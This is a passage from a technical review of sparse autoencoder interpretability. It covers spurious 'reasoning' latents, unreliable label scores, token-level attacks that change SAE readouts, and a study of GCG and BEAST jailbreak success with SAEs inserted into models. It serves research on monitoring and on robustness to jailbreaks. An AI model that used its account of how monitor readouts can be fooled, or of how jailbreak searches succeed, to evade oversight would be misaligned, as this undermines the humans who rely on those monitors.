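| Effect of injection | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

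In each main configuration, between 45% and 90% of candidates responded to injection, including those with small effects, and between 23% and 66% had a large effect. In the two Gemma 2 models, which Ma and colleagues tested separately, no more than 8% of candidates had a large effect.

Chance explains little of this, even though each latent's result is the best of eight attempts. With 500 texts in each group, a d of 0.2 is already about three standard errors from zero. A stronger objection is that all eight methods inserted the latent's own top tokens. Some latents may react to any out-of-place word at the start of a text, and a run with random tokens would have identified them.

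The injected tokens also don't fully account for how strongly the latents activate. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, injection raised the median activation from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 on real reasoning text. The mean rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues call parity. This configuration had the largest share of unresponsive candidates, so the gap in medians might be smaller in others.

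Ma and colleagues conclude that superficial word patterns activate most of the candidate latents. The large effects support this conclusion well, but a small effect could also come from a latent that responds both to "therefore" and to an actual deduction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out such mixed latents.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then used Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples for the latents that injection had barely affected, testing up to 20 latents per configuration. Gemini received each latent's top tokens and several reasoning texts marked with the latent's activations, and proposed a pattern that the latent might be detecting. It then wrote five non-reasoning texts that fit the pattern, and reworded five of the latent's top reasoning texts without changing the reasoning.

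The thresholds for a valid counterexample depend on the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning texts:

τ = 0.5 × highest activation

Valid false positive: activation above τ

Valid false negative: activation below 0.1τ

If the highest activation is 200, a non-reasoning text must activate the latent above 100, and a paraphrase must keep it below 10. The search ran for up to ten rounds but stopped early if it found three valid examples of each kind. Gemini then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

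It judged none of the 248 latents analysed in the main configurations to be genuine reasoning latents. It classed 236 of them, with high confidence, as confounds, meaning they respond to something that merely accompanies reasoning. A further 126 analyses in the other configurations found no genuine latents either.

Some of the published counterexamples are convincing. The top examples for one latent in Gemma 3 4B come from the opening steps of simple word problems. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the latent detects the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". The sentence "First, I need to wipe the table" activated the latent about as strongly as a real plan for solving a problem. The latent did not activate on a paraphrase of one of the word problems, which explains that a girl with 6 stamps loses 1, so subtraction is the right step and 5 remain. "Reasoning" is therefore a bad label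 for this latent, since it gives both false positives and false negatives.

Other counterexamples are weaker. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, someone assembling a bookshelf has to work out which board goes at the bottom and decides to look for the pre-drilled holes, which most people would call reasoning. In one supposed paraphrase, the original writer thinks about where AI research has been advancing, while the new version only states the current trends, so a latent that represented deliberation ought to switch off. Ma and colleagues report no check by human readers, so nobody knows how many of the counterexamples would hold up.

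The new interpretations also need testing. Gemini described one latent as responding to a vocabulary that includes "birds", "eggs", "tax" and "interface". Texts that Gemini generated to fit this description did activate the latent, but the same kind of evidence supported the "reasoning" label.

### What zero out of 248 can establish

Three false positives and three false negatives prove that a label fails on some texts. But Gemini wrote every example to make the label fail, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it fails on ordinary text.

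Even a fairly accurate latent could fail this test. Suppose a latent behaves correctly on 90% of Gemini's attempts, and the attempts are independent. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. If three successes of each kind were enough to reject a latent, this one would be rejected about 79% of the time.

The speed of the searches suggests that most of the tested latents were much worse than that. Of the 153 searches whose length Ma and colleagues report, 75% ended within two rounds, after at most ten attempts of each kind. A latent that was right 90% of the time would fail that quickly only about once in 200 searches. Three searches ran for all ten rounds, and Gemini still classified those latents as confounds. These three would be the most interesting for a person to examine.

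The study also lacks a positive control, a latent already known to be genuine that passes the whole test. Without one, a result of zero could mean that the candidates were bad or that the test is too strict for any latent to pass. The simplest control would apply the same procedure to a less disputed concept, such as French text, with English sentences full of French loanwords as attempted false positives. If Gemini rejected the best French latent as well, its verdicts on the reasoning latents would be weak evidence against them.

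Another option is an artificial task in which the researcher knows the right answer in advance. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera uses such a task to try out a different test, which switches latents off to see whether they are causally necessary. The method also limits the expected share of false discoveries when researchers test many latents at once. A comparison with randomly chosen latents would also have helped, by showing whether the "reasoning" candidates fail any faster than latents that nobody had proposed.

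Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to individual latents chosen by contrasting reasoning and non-reasoning text, and they do not claim that SAEs cannot represent reasoning. Information about reasoning could be spread over many latents, or the model could represent it in a nonlinear way that no single latent captures. They advise researchers to treat a difference in activation between the two kinds of text as a hypothesis to test.

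They also ran a small steering experiment, which judges latents by their effect on the model's behaviour. They took the top three candidates at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and added each latent's decoder direction to the residual stream, scaled to twice the latent's highest activation. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

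| Steered latent | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper describes these results as "minimal changes or degradations in accuracy", and its abstract mentions only "minimal changes". That fits latent 578, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. It is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering may have disrupted the model's output so badly that it often gave no valid answer. Ma and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction of the same size, so the drops show that strong steering can do damage but are poor evidence about whether these latents represent reasoning.

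### Why sparse coding can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect latents to follow cues. They model a hidden state on reasoning text as

h = a · v_1 + b · g

Here v_1 is the direction of a cue that reasoning texts share, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random, spread evenly over n directions orthogonal to v_1 and to each other, and b sets its strength. A component's energy is its squared length, which averages b² for the varying part.

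They then assume a perfect dictionary W, with one latent for each of these directions, and choose the latent values z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖_1

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values. The solution moves each coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than λ/2.

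Take b = 1, λ = 0.4 and n = 100. Every coordinate then shrinks by 0.2. A cue of strength a = 1 shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 0.8² = 64% of its energy. The varied part starts with the same average energy, but it is spread over 100 directions, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.1. On average, about five of the 100 coordinates are larger than 0.2, and each of those loses 0.2 as well. The theorem puts an upper limit on the share of the varied energy that survives:

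surviving share ≤ 2φ(u) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

The function φ is the height of the standard normal curve. In this example u is 2, so at most 5.4% of the varied energy survives, and the exact formula in the proof gives about 1.2%. With the same penalty but only ten varying directions, about a third would survive, so the suppression depends heavily on how widely the variation is spread.

This is an idealised decoder, which receives the correct dictionary and finds the best code for each hidden state separately. A real SAE has to learn its dictionary and encoder together.

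Many SAEs also use a sparsity rule that doesn't shrink the values it keeps. JumpReLU is one such rule, and with the example's cut-off of 0.2 it would keep about 26% of the varied energy. Ma and colleagues prove a separate limit for TopK, but with ten active latents and 100 varying directions that limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Direct calculation shows that TopK keeps roughly 40% of the varied energy in that case. The cue keeps all its energy under both rules, so it still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than in the theorem.

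A more basic limitation is that reasoning texts in the model share only the cue. If reasoning had a stable direction, that direction would behave exactly like v_1 under the penalty. The theorem explains why a sparse code would capture a recurring phrase rather than scattered variation, but it assumes that reasoning is scattered. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

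### Harder negatives for label scores

Ordinary label scores can miss the same mistakes. In detection scoring, the snippets that do not activate the latent are often chosen at random. Suppose someone labels the "First, I need to" latent "step-by-step problem solving". Random web snippets seldom solve a problem step by step, so the scorer could easily separate them from the activating snippets, and the wrong label would get a high score. But the paraphrased stamp problem does solve a problem step by step, so the scorer would wrongly predict that it activates the latent.

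Such a text is a hard negative, meaning that it closely resembles the activating texts but does not activate the latent. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select negative sentences by their similarity to the activating ones. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and report that the closer negatives expose biases in existing labelling methods. They also split each label into components, since one latent may respond to several unrelated patterns, and use a tree search to revise the label repeatedly.

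Hard negatives reveal labels that are too broad, but they are less useful for labels that are too narrow, because the texts that would reveal the problem do activate the latent. For example, if a latent labelled "mathematical planning" is also active on sentences about wiping tables, an evaluator has to find or write those sentences. Token injection and Gemini's false positives provide such texts, so they complement hard negatives.

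Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider labels inferred from observed behaviour superficial. In *SAEVerbalizer*, they train a language model to label a latent from its decoder direction alone, without example texts. Such a label is not fitted to a handful of snippets, but hard negatives can still test whether it correctly predicts when the latent is active.

### How much a label score depends on the pipeline

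A label score is useful only if another run of the same test would give a similar result. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores for the same latent change when the testing procedure changes. They used about 250 latents for each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the label and the wording of the label. They scored the labels by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a language model grades how well natural snippets match the label, and the score is high if the latent activates most strongly on the matching snippets.

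Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

An ICC near 1 means that each latent keeps roughly the same score under the changed conditions. An ICC near zero means that a latent's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in another, and the estimate can fall slightly below zero. The results for Apertus-8B were:

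| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label has little effect on scores except in fuzzing, but drawing different examples from the same corpus makes individual latents' scores nearly unrepeatable. On Pythia-160M, which examples were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the SAE's architecture accounted for less than 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

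Some of the variation between corpora is probably real, since a latent for a programming term should score differently on computer code than on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both general text collections, and the ten latents with the best simulation scores on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict. Even between two draws of the same corpus, the ten best latents for simulation, detection and purity overlapped no more than roughly chance would predict.

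If nearly all latents deserve similar scores, the ICC will be low even when measurement error is modest, because the latents have few stable differences between them. Averages over many latents were fairly steady. On Pythia-160M, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora. The instability therefore matters most when someone selects individual latents by their scores, as an overseer would when choosing which ones to monitor.

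The samples were also small. Each corpus had 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used for their labels. Larger samples would probably make the scores more repeatable. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer model and one layer per language model, and they do not claim that their results hold for others.

High average scores can be misleading too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an automated interpretability score of 0.87 for random baselines, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A score of 0.87 is therefore weak evidence that training has found meaningful latents.

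Some of the metrics used to evaluate SAEs are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench by rerunning them on the same SAE with new random seeds, comparing them with known answers on synthetic SAEs, and checking whether they could distinguish different stages of training. Two disentanglement metrics, one for removing a misleading cue and one for isolating a single category, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends dropping them.

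As a minimum safeguard for label scores, van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring with several independent draws of examples. Researchers should treat the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the overlap between the top latents of different draws is less than twice the chance level. A score that passes this check is repeatable, but the label may still be wrong. For example, if the negative examples are chosen at random, the label "step-by-step problem solving" could get the same high score for the "First, I need to" latent on every draw.

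## Why can meaning and latent activations come apart?

Either the language model or the SAE can cause a latent to switch off although the meaning stays the same, or to activate without its concept. Four explanations fit the experiments so far: sparsity rules magnify small differences, concepts share directions in the hidden state, the dictionary is only one of several that would fit the same model, and the edit changed the model's hidden state. All four can be true at once, but they need different fixes. A better SAE might fix problems with the sparsity rule or the dictionary, but it can't undo a change in the hidden state.

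### How small a change can swap two latents?

Take a TopK SAE in which latent i is just inside the top k and latent j is just outside. Their pre-activations are p_i = w_i · h + b_i and p_j = w_j · h + b_j, where w_i and w_j are the latents' rows in the encoder matrix. If an edit moves the hidden state from h to h + δ, the gap between them becomes

(p_i − p_j) + (w_i − w_j) · δ

The latents swap when this falls below zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift of length ‖δ‖ can reduce the gap by at most ‖w_i − w_j‖ · ‖δ‖, and it achieves this when it points along w_j − w_i. The shortest shift that closes the gap is therefore

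‖δ‖_min = (p_i − p_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

In the earlier top-2 example, the gap was 0.05. If the encoder rows are orthonormal, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is √2 and the shortest shift is about 0.035. A hidden state made up of just those three latents has length 4.15, so a shift of less than 1% can replace half the readout. Similarly, switching off a JumpReLU latent with threshold θ_i takes a shift of at least (p_i − θ_i) / ‖w_i‖.

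A shift in a random direction typically changes the gap by only about ‖w_i − w_j‖ · ‖δ‖ / √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random shift would have to be roughly 64 times as long as the best one to close the same gap. This helps explain why a search can do more damage than random noise. Real attacks fall between the random and best cases, because an attacker chooses a token and can't set δ directly.

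Near-ties alone do not easily explain the largest effects. With 100 active latents, each swap changes the concept overlap ratio by one percentage point, so a fall to 25% takes 75 swaps. Suppose the rows are orthonormal and the 100 latents have values of about 2, which gives the hidden state a length of about 20. If 75 active latents are each paired with a different inactive latent that is 0.05 lower, the shortest shift that swaps every pair is 0.05 × √(75/2), or about 0.31. That is only 1.5% of the hidden state's length, but it depends on having 75 such near-ties. If the gaps are 1 instead, the shift has to be about 6.1, or 31% of the length.

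Huang and colleagues found crowding at the cutoff, but they measured only the gap between the last selected latent and the first rejected one, so their result doesn't show whether dozens of others are nearly as close. Some attacks on single latents are also hard to explain as near-ties. In two of Li and colleagues' published examples, replacing one token moved a latent by more than a thousand ranks.

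To test the threshold explanation, an evaluator could save the pre-activations before and after each edit. A standard optimisation routine can then find the shortest δ that would produce the observed swaps, and the evaluator can compare its length with the distance the hidden state moved. If the two are similar, thresholds are the main problem. If the hidden state moved much further than the swaps required, thresholds may have determined which latents dropped out, but something else caused the disturbance.

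### Interference between concepts

That calculation assumes orthonormal rows for simplicity. A space with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but the SAE that Li and colleagues attacked on Llama 3 8B has 131,000 latents, or about 32 per dimension. Language models probably have the same shortage, because they handle far more concepts than they have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that they represent concepts as directions that overlap slightly, which works as long as few concepts are present at once.

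The cost is interference. If a hidden state is a sum of concept directions v_i of length 1, each with strength a_i, then measuring concept j along its own direction gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all i other than j

The second term comes from other concepts and is usually small enough for a threshold to remove. But suppose concept j is absent and 40 other concepts each overlap with it by 0.05. An input that contains all 40 at strength 0.5 adds 40 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1 to the measurement for j, which may be enough to activate j's latent. Ordinary text might never combine those 40 concepts, but an attacker can search for inputs that do.

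Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether interference of this kind makes networks easy to attack. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Networks trained on sparser features packed more of them into the 20 units, and attacks of a fixed relative size generally did more damage to those networks, although vulnerability dipped where features paired up in opposite directions. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the one trained on attacked inputs.

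Their evidence from a real network, the image classifier ResNet18, is less direct because they could not set its level of superposition. They used SAE reconstruction as a stand-in, reasoning that denser superposition is harder to reconstruct, and found that SAEs reconstructed adversarially trained versions better at the same sparsity. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but robust training might also confine the hidden states to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not interference had fallen.

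*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) uses a synthetic task in which a program can compute the correct answer after any perturbation. Each input has several blocks of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. An attack succeeds only if the network's answer changes while the correct class stays the same. Unlike with ordinary text, no human judge is needed to check whether the input's meaning has changed.

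The network has to squeeze the input through fewer dimensions than there are classes. For an attack from class s to class t, Stevinson and colleagues prove that the most efficient perturbation points along

W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s)

Here W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The difference between two readout directions also appears in the formula for swapping latents. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a similarity of 0. When the network had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

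Interference also explains when attacks transfer between networks. When the training inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations made every network arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The results for image classifiers are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to a vision transformer that sorts pictures into ten classes. The overlaps between class directions predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes well when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Average interference fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten, yet accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. In these classifiers, interference is a better guide to the form an attack takes than to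 whether one exists. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and they accept that it isn't necessary.

All of this evidence comes from toy networks and image models, where an attacker can adjust every input number slightly. Changing one token in a text is a much coarser edit. In the closest test on language models, Bolik and colleagues added random latent directions to hidden states, which reproduced only part of the pattern that real adjectives cause. So interference probably contributes, but it isn't the whole explanation.

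To test whether interference explains Li and colleagues' attacks, an evaluator could check which latents the edit activates. If "UITableView" activates latents for programming, the SAE is responding to a word that is in the text. If it activates an unrelated latent, such as one for medieval farming, interference is a better explanation, especially if that latent's direction overlaps with the directions for programming.

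### Would another dictionary give a different readout?

A fixed SAE always gives the same readout for the same hidden state. But if a second SAE trained on the same states would divide them up differently, then some of the first SAE's latents are arbitrary, and losing one does not necessarily mean that a concept is gone.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often this happens. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. A latent reappears in another SAE if some latent there has a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE with the same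 dictionary size:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

Raising k made TopK latents less reproducible, and Huang and colleagues found that it also made them less stable under paraphrase. More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

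Unstable latents mostly respond to surface details. Automatic labels mention a substring for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable latents. Unstable latents also matter less to reconstruction, since removing a set of them harmed it much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappear, but as a group they occupy much the same region of hidden-state space from one SAE to the next, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well. This shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues say it doesn't prove that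 every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

Unstable latents are too rare to account for the attack results by themselves. In the main setup, about 1,600 of the 16,384 latents are unstable, and on average each is active on 0.18% of tokens, so about 3 of the 64 latents active on a given token are unstable. If an edit deactivated all three, the overlap would fall by less than five percentage points. Another 38% of latents reappear in some SAEs but not reliably, so the arbitrary part of a readout could be much larger. These figures are for GPT-2, and the SAEs that Li and colleagues attacked may differ.

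A dictionary can represent a concept in even more ways when the concept varies continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents dates, temperatures and colours along smooth curves and surfaces, known as manifolds. An SAE could represent such a curve with a few latents that are all active along its whole length and vary in strength. The five types of SAE they trained mostly used many latents instead, each active on a short stretch of the curve. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade.

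A small change in meaning can then produce a large change in the readout. Moving from 1989 to 1990 changes both the last digit and the decade, so it could switch off most of the latents that represent the date, even though the years are adjacent. Moving ten years, from 1979 to 1989, would keep the latents for the last digit. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries differ between runs because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into stretches.

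They propose reading latents in groups, which they identify by finding latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. On one SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, but they regard it as an unreliable workaround because some latents belong to several patterns at once. The method still suggests a useful check on the attacks. If an edit replaces most of the latents but few of the groups, it has changed which latents express the readout's content more than it has changed the content itself.

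A second SAE trained from different starting weights would provide another check. Suppose an attack removes 75% of the top latents from the SAE it targets. If the same edited text removes only 35% from the second SAE, most of the damage is specific to the first SAE. If it removes nearly as much from both, the cause is more likely a shared weakness or a large change in the hidden state.

### What each SAE design assumes about concepts

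Variation comes from the encoder's design as well as from random starting weights, because the design limits which concepts a latent can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these limits by identifying the region of hidden-state space where a latent is active.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. For example, if a model placed temperatures along a straight line, any latent active for "lukewarm" but not "cold" would also be active for "boiling". These false positives would have a cause unrelated to the one in Ma and colleagues' theorem, where sparsity favours a recurring cue.

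TopK latents compete with each other, which makes their regions more flexible. They suit concepts that lie in different directions from the origin, but using a fixed k means assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed both limits on artificial data. In two dimensions, they tested one cluster of points that a straight line could separate from the rest and one that it couldn't. They scored latents by F1, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is 1 at best. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on the separable cluster and no more than 0.5 on the other. In 128 dimensions, they used five clusters, which varied along as few as 6 dimensions and as many as 126. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied along.

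Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which activates latents according to how close the hidden state is to a set of learned points. Its best latents scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. It also had the cleanest latents on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on DINOv2, an image model. None of these tests used a large language model, and all used concepts that exclude each other, whereas a sentence can be about insurance, contracts and August at once. They present SpaDE as an illustration, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

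Li and colleagues found similar effects with JumpReLU on Gemma and TopK on Llama, so the assumptions of one design can't be the main reason for the attack results. Those assumptions may matter more for wrong labels. If a latent's false positives all lie beyond the concept on the same side of a flat boundary, and a distance-based SAE trained on the same states avoids them, then the design caused them.

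### Did the edit change the model's own state?

A new token can change the text's meaning, and even when it doesn't, it can disturb the model's computation. In both cases, the SAE's activations may accurately reflect a change in the hidden state. The probe check doesn't rule this out, since each probe measures only one direction of the hidden state.

Li and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the attacks affect the model itself. They conclude from the probes that the attacks leave the model's representations largely intact. But they explain why untargeted attacks work better in deeper layers by saying that minor perturbations "can lead to disproportionate changes in model activations". If that is right, at least part of the change in the readout comes from the model.

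An image experiment by Stevinson and colleagues shows that an SAE's latents can accurately reflect a disturbance in a model's state. They altered images so that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, misclassified them, and then replaced one layer's hidden states with an SAE's reconstruction. If the latents had missed the disturbance, the reconstruction would have removed it and restored the right answer. This happened for only 1% to 2% of the images at three of the four layers tested, and for 11% at the last, so the latents evidently captured the disturbance. However, these attacks targeted the model rather than the SAE, so they were bound to change the model's state, whereas Li and colleagues' attacks needed only to change the latents.

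An evaluator could separate the two cases by plotting the overlap of latents against the distance ‖h′ − h‖ between hidden states for many pairs of texts, including synonym swaps, paraphrases and unrelated sentences. Distance has an advantage over cosine similarity here because the subtraction cancels any constant amount that the fixed phrase "The previous sentence is about" adds to every hidden state.

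The adversarial edits could then go on the same plot. If they have about as much overlap as ordinary pairs at the same distance, the SAE is responding to them as it does to any other change of that size, and the search has only found tokens that disturb the model. If they have much less overlap, the search has found directions in which the SAE itself is fragile.

Combined with readers' judgements of the meaning, the plot would narrow down the cause of a large change in the readout:

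| Hidden state | Meaning, according to readers | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved little | Unchanged | The SAE is fragile, because of its sparsity rule or its dictionary |
| Moved far | Unchanged | The edit disturbed the language model, and the SAE reflects that |
| Moved far | Changed | The readout may be right to change, if its new labels fit the new text |
| Moved little | Changed | The model barely registered the new meaning at this position, so the new readout may fit it only by luck |

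The SAE's readout in the second row is hard to call right or wrong, because it fails by a meaning criterion but may accurately describe the model's state. An overseer who wants to know what the user wrote would count it as an error, while a researcher studying how the model processes strange tokens might find it useful.

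## What changes when the autoencoder is judged by the model's behaviour?

A behaviour test replaces the hidden state h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and examines what the model then outputs. It doesn't use labels. Loss recovered is an average-case test of this kind. An adversarial test searches for prompts that make the model with ĥ in place produce something it should refuse.

Inserting an SAE seems to make a model's behaviour harder to attack, even though Li and colleagues found the SAE's readout easy to change. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted pretrained SAEs into six open models and sent them about 218 harmful requests, each followed by a string of tokens that an automatic search had chosen to make the model comply. The search had full access to the system it attacked, including any SAE. With Greedy Coordinate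 Gradient (GCG), which Li and colleagues also adapted, the median success rate fell from 55.0% without an SAE to 19.05% with one. With BEAST, a search that doesn't use gradients, it fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

The results for individual models are less consistent. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer, without and with the SAE.

| Model | Plain request | GCG | BEAST |
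| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8 → 8.3 | 53.2 → 23.9 | 13.8 → 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 → 1.8 | 77.3 → 38.1 | 16.2 → 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8 → 33.5 | 74.8 → 41.5 | 31.2 → 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 → 26.1 | 49.5 → 14.2 | 12.4 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 → 10.1 | 43.1 → 5.5 | 22.5 → 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 → 16.1 | 53.2 → 16.1 | 26.0 → 8.8 |

BEAST barely worked as an attack. On four of the six unmodified models, the plain request succeeded more often than the request with BEAST's string, so the drop in BEAST's median is poor evidence about resistance to attack. GCG clearly worked on the unmodified models, but once the SAE was in place, it did no better than the plain request on Mistral and worse on both Llama models.

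On Llama 70B, strings made for the unmodified model succeeded against the SAE version 18.1% of the time, compared with 5.5% for strings optimised against that version directly. An attacker with full access can use either kind, so 5.5% understates the risk. If the attacker uses the most successful of the three options for each model (plain request, transferred string or GCG's direct attack), the median success rate is 25.0% with the SAE, still less than half the rate without it.

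### Why a bottleneck can hinder a search

A search that uses gradients has to work out how a change in the hidden state affects the output. With a ReLU SAE in the way, the rate at which ĥ responds to h is

∂ĥ/∂h = W_dec A W_enc

where A is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active latent and a 0 for each inactive one. The rank of this product is at most the number of active latents. If 11 latents are active in Gemma 2 9B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, the gradient at that position passes through at most 11 directions. It carries no information about what would happen if an inactive latent switched on.

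Saiyed and colleagues measured some signs of this difficulty. On Llama 8B, adding the SAE raised the average cosine similarity between successive gradients from 0.50 to 0.80 and increased the search's loss by 31%. They argue that gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients without removing the weakness, can't explain the protection, because gradients still flow through the SAE. But those gradients can still guide the search poorly. A strong search that doesn't use gradients would show whether masking explains the protection, but BEAST wasn't strong enough.

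They also found that sparser SAEs blocked more of the strings made for the unmodified Gemma 2 9B. Those strings succeeded 77.3% of the time without an SAE, and the rate with one rose with the average number of active latents:

| Active latents | Success of transferred strings |
| --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

The trend is much less convincing on Llama 8B, where going from 32 to 256 active latents raised the rate from 0.5% to 2.3%, or from about one request to five. The SAE in the main experiment, at the same layer of the same model, let through 22.5%. The choice of SAE evidently mattered more than the number of active latents. These figures are for transferred strings, so they don't show how sparsity affects an attacker who takes the SAE into account.

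### Protection or damage?

An SAE with 11 active latents usually discards more of the hidden state than one with 310. The sparsity trend could therefore partly reflect damage to the model, because a model that can't write coherently can't write a harmful answer. Saiyed and colleagues describe a tradeoff between defence and ordinary performance, with intermediate layers offering the best balance, but they ran no ordinary benchmark. They measure clean behaviour by how often a plain harmful request succeeds. On Llama 8B, the SAE raised that rate from 18.8% to 26.1%, making the model less safe when nobody was optimising against it.

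Other experiments show that inserting an SAE can greatly reduce a model's performance. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tested models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Llama 3.1 8B passed 67.6% of the tasks without an SAE. With an ordinary SAE inserted, the median pass rate across layers was 20.1%, although the SAEs at the three layers they checked recovered 96% to 99% of the loss. Saiyed and colleagues used different SAEs on the same model, and SAEs for two smaller models did far less harm. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports a similar problem in a model that handles images and text. Replacing the hidden states of the image tokens lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing those of all tokens reduced it to near chance and made the model's responses incoherent.

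A test with 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, none of them optimised for these models, also hints at damage. With the SAE, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one classifier, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. It did not fall when success was judged by a check for refusal phrases (96.0% without the SAE and 96.9% with it). If the SAE had made the models refuse more often, that third rate should have fallen too. Less useful answers would fit all three results better, though this is only an inference from averages.

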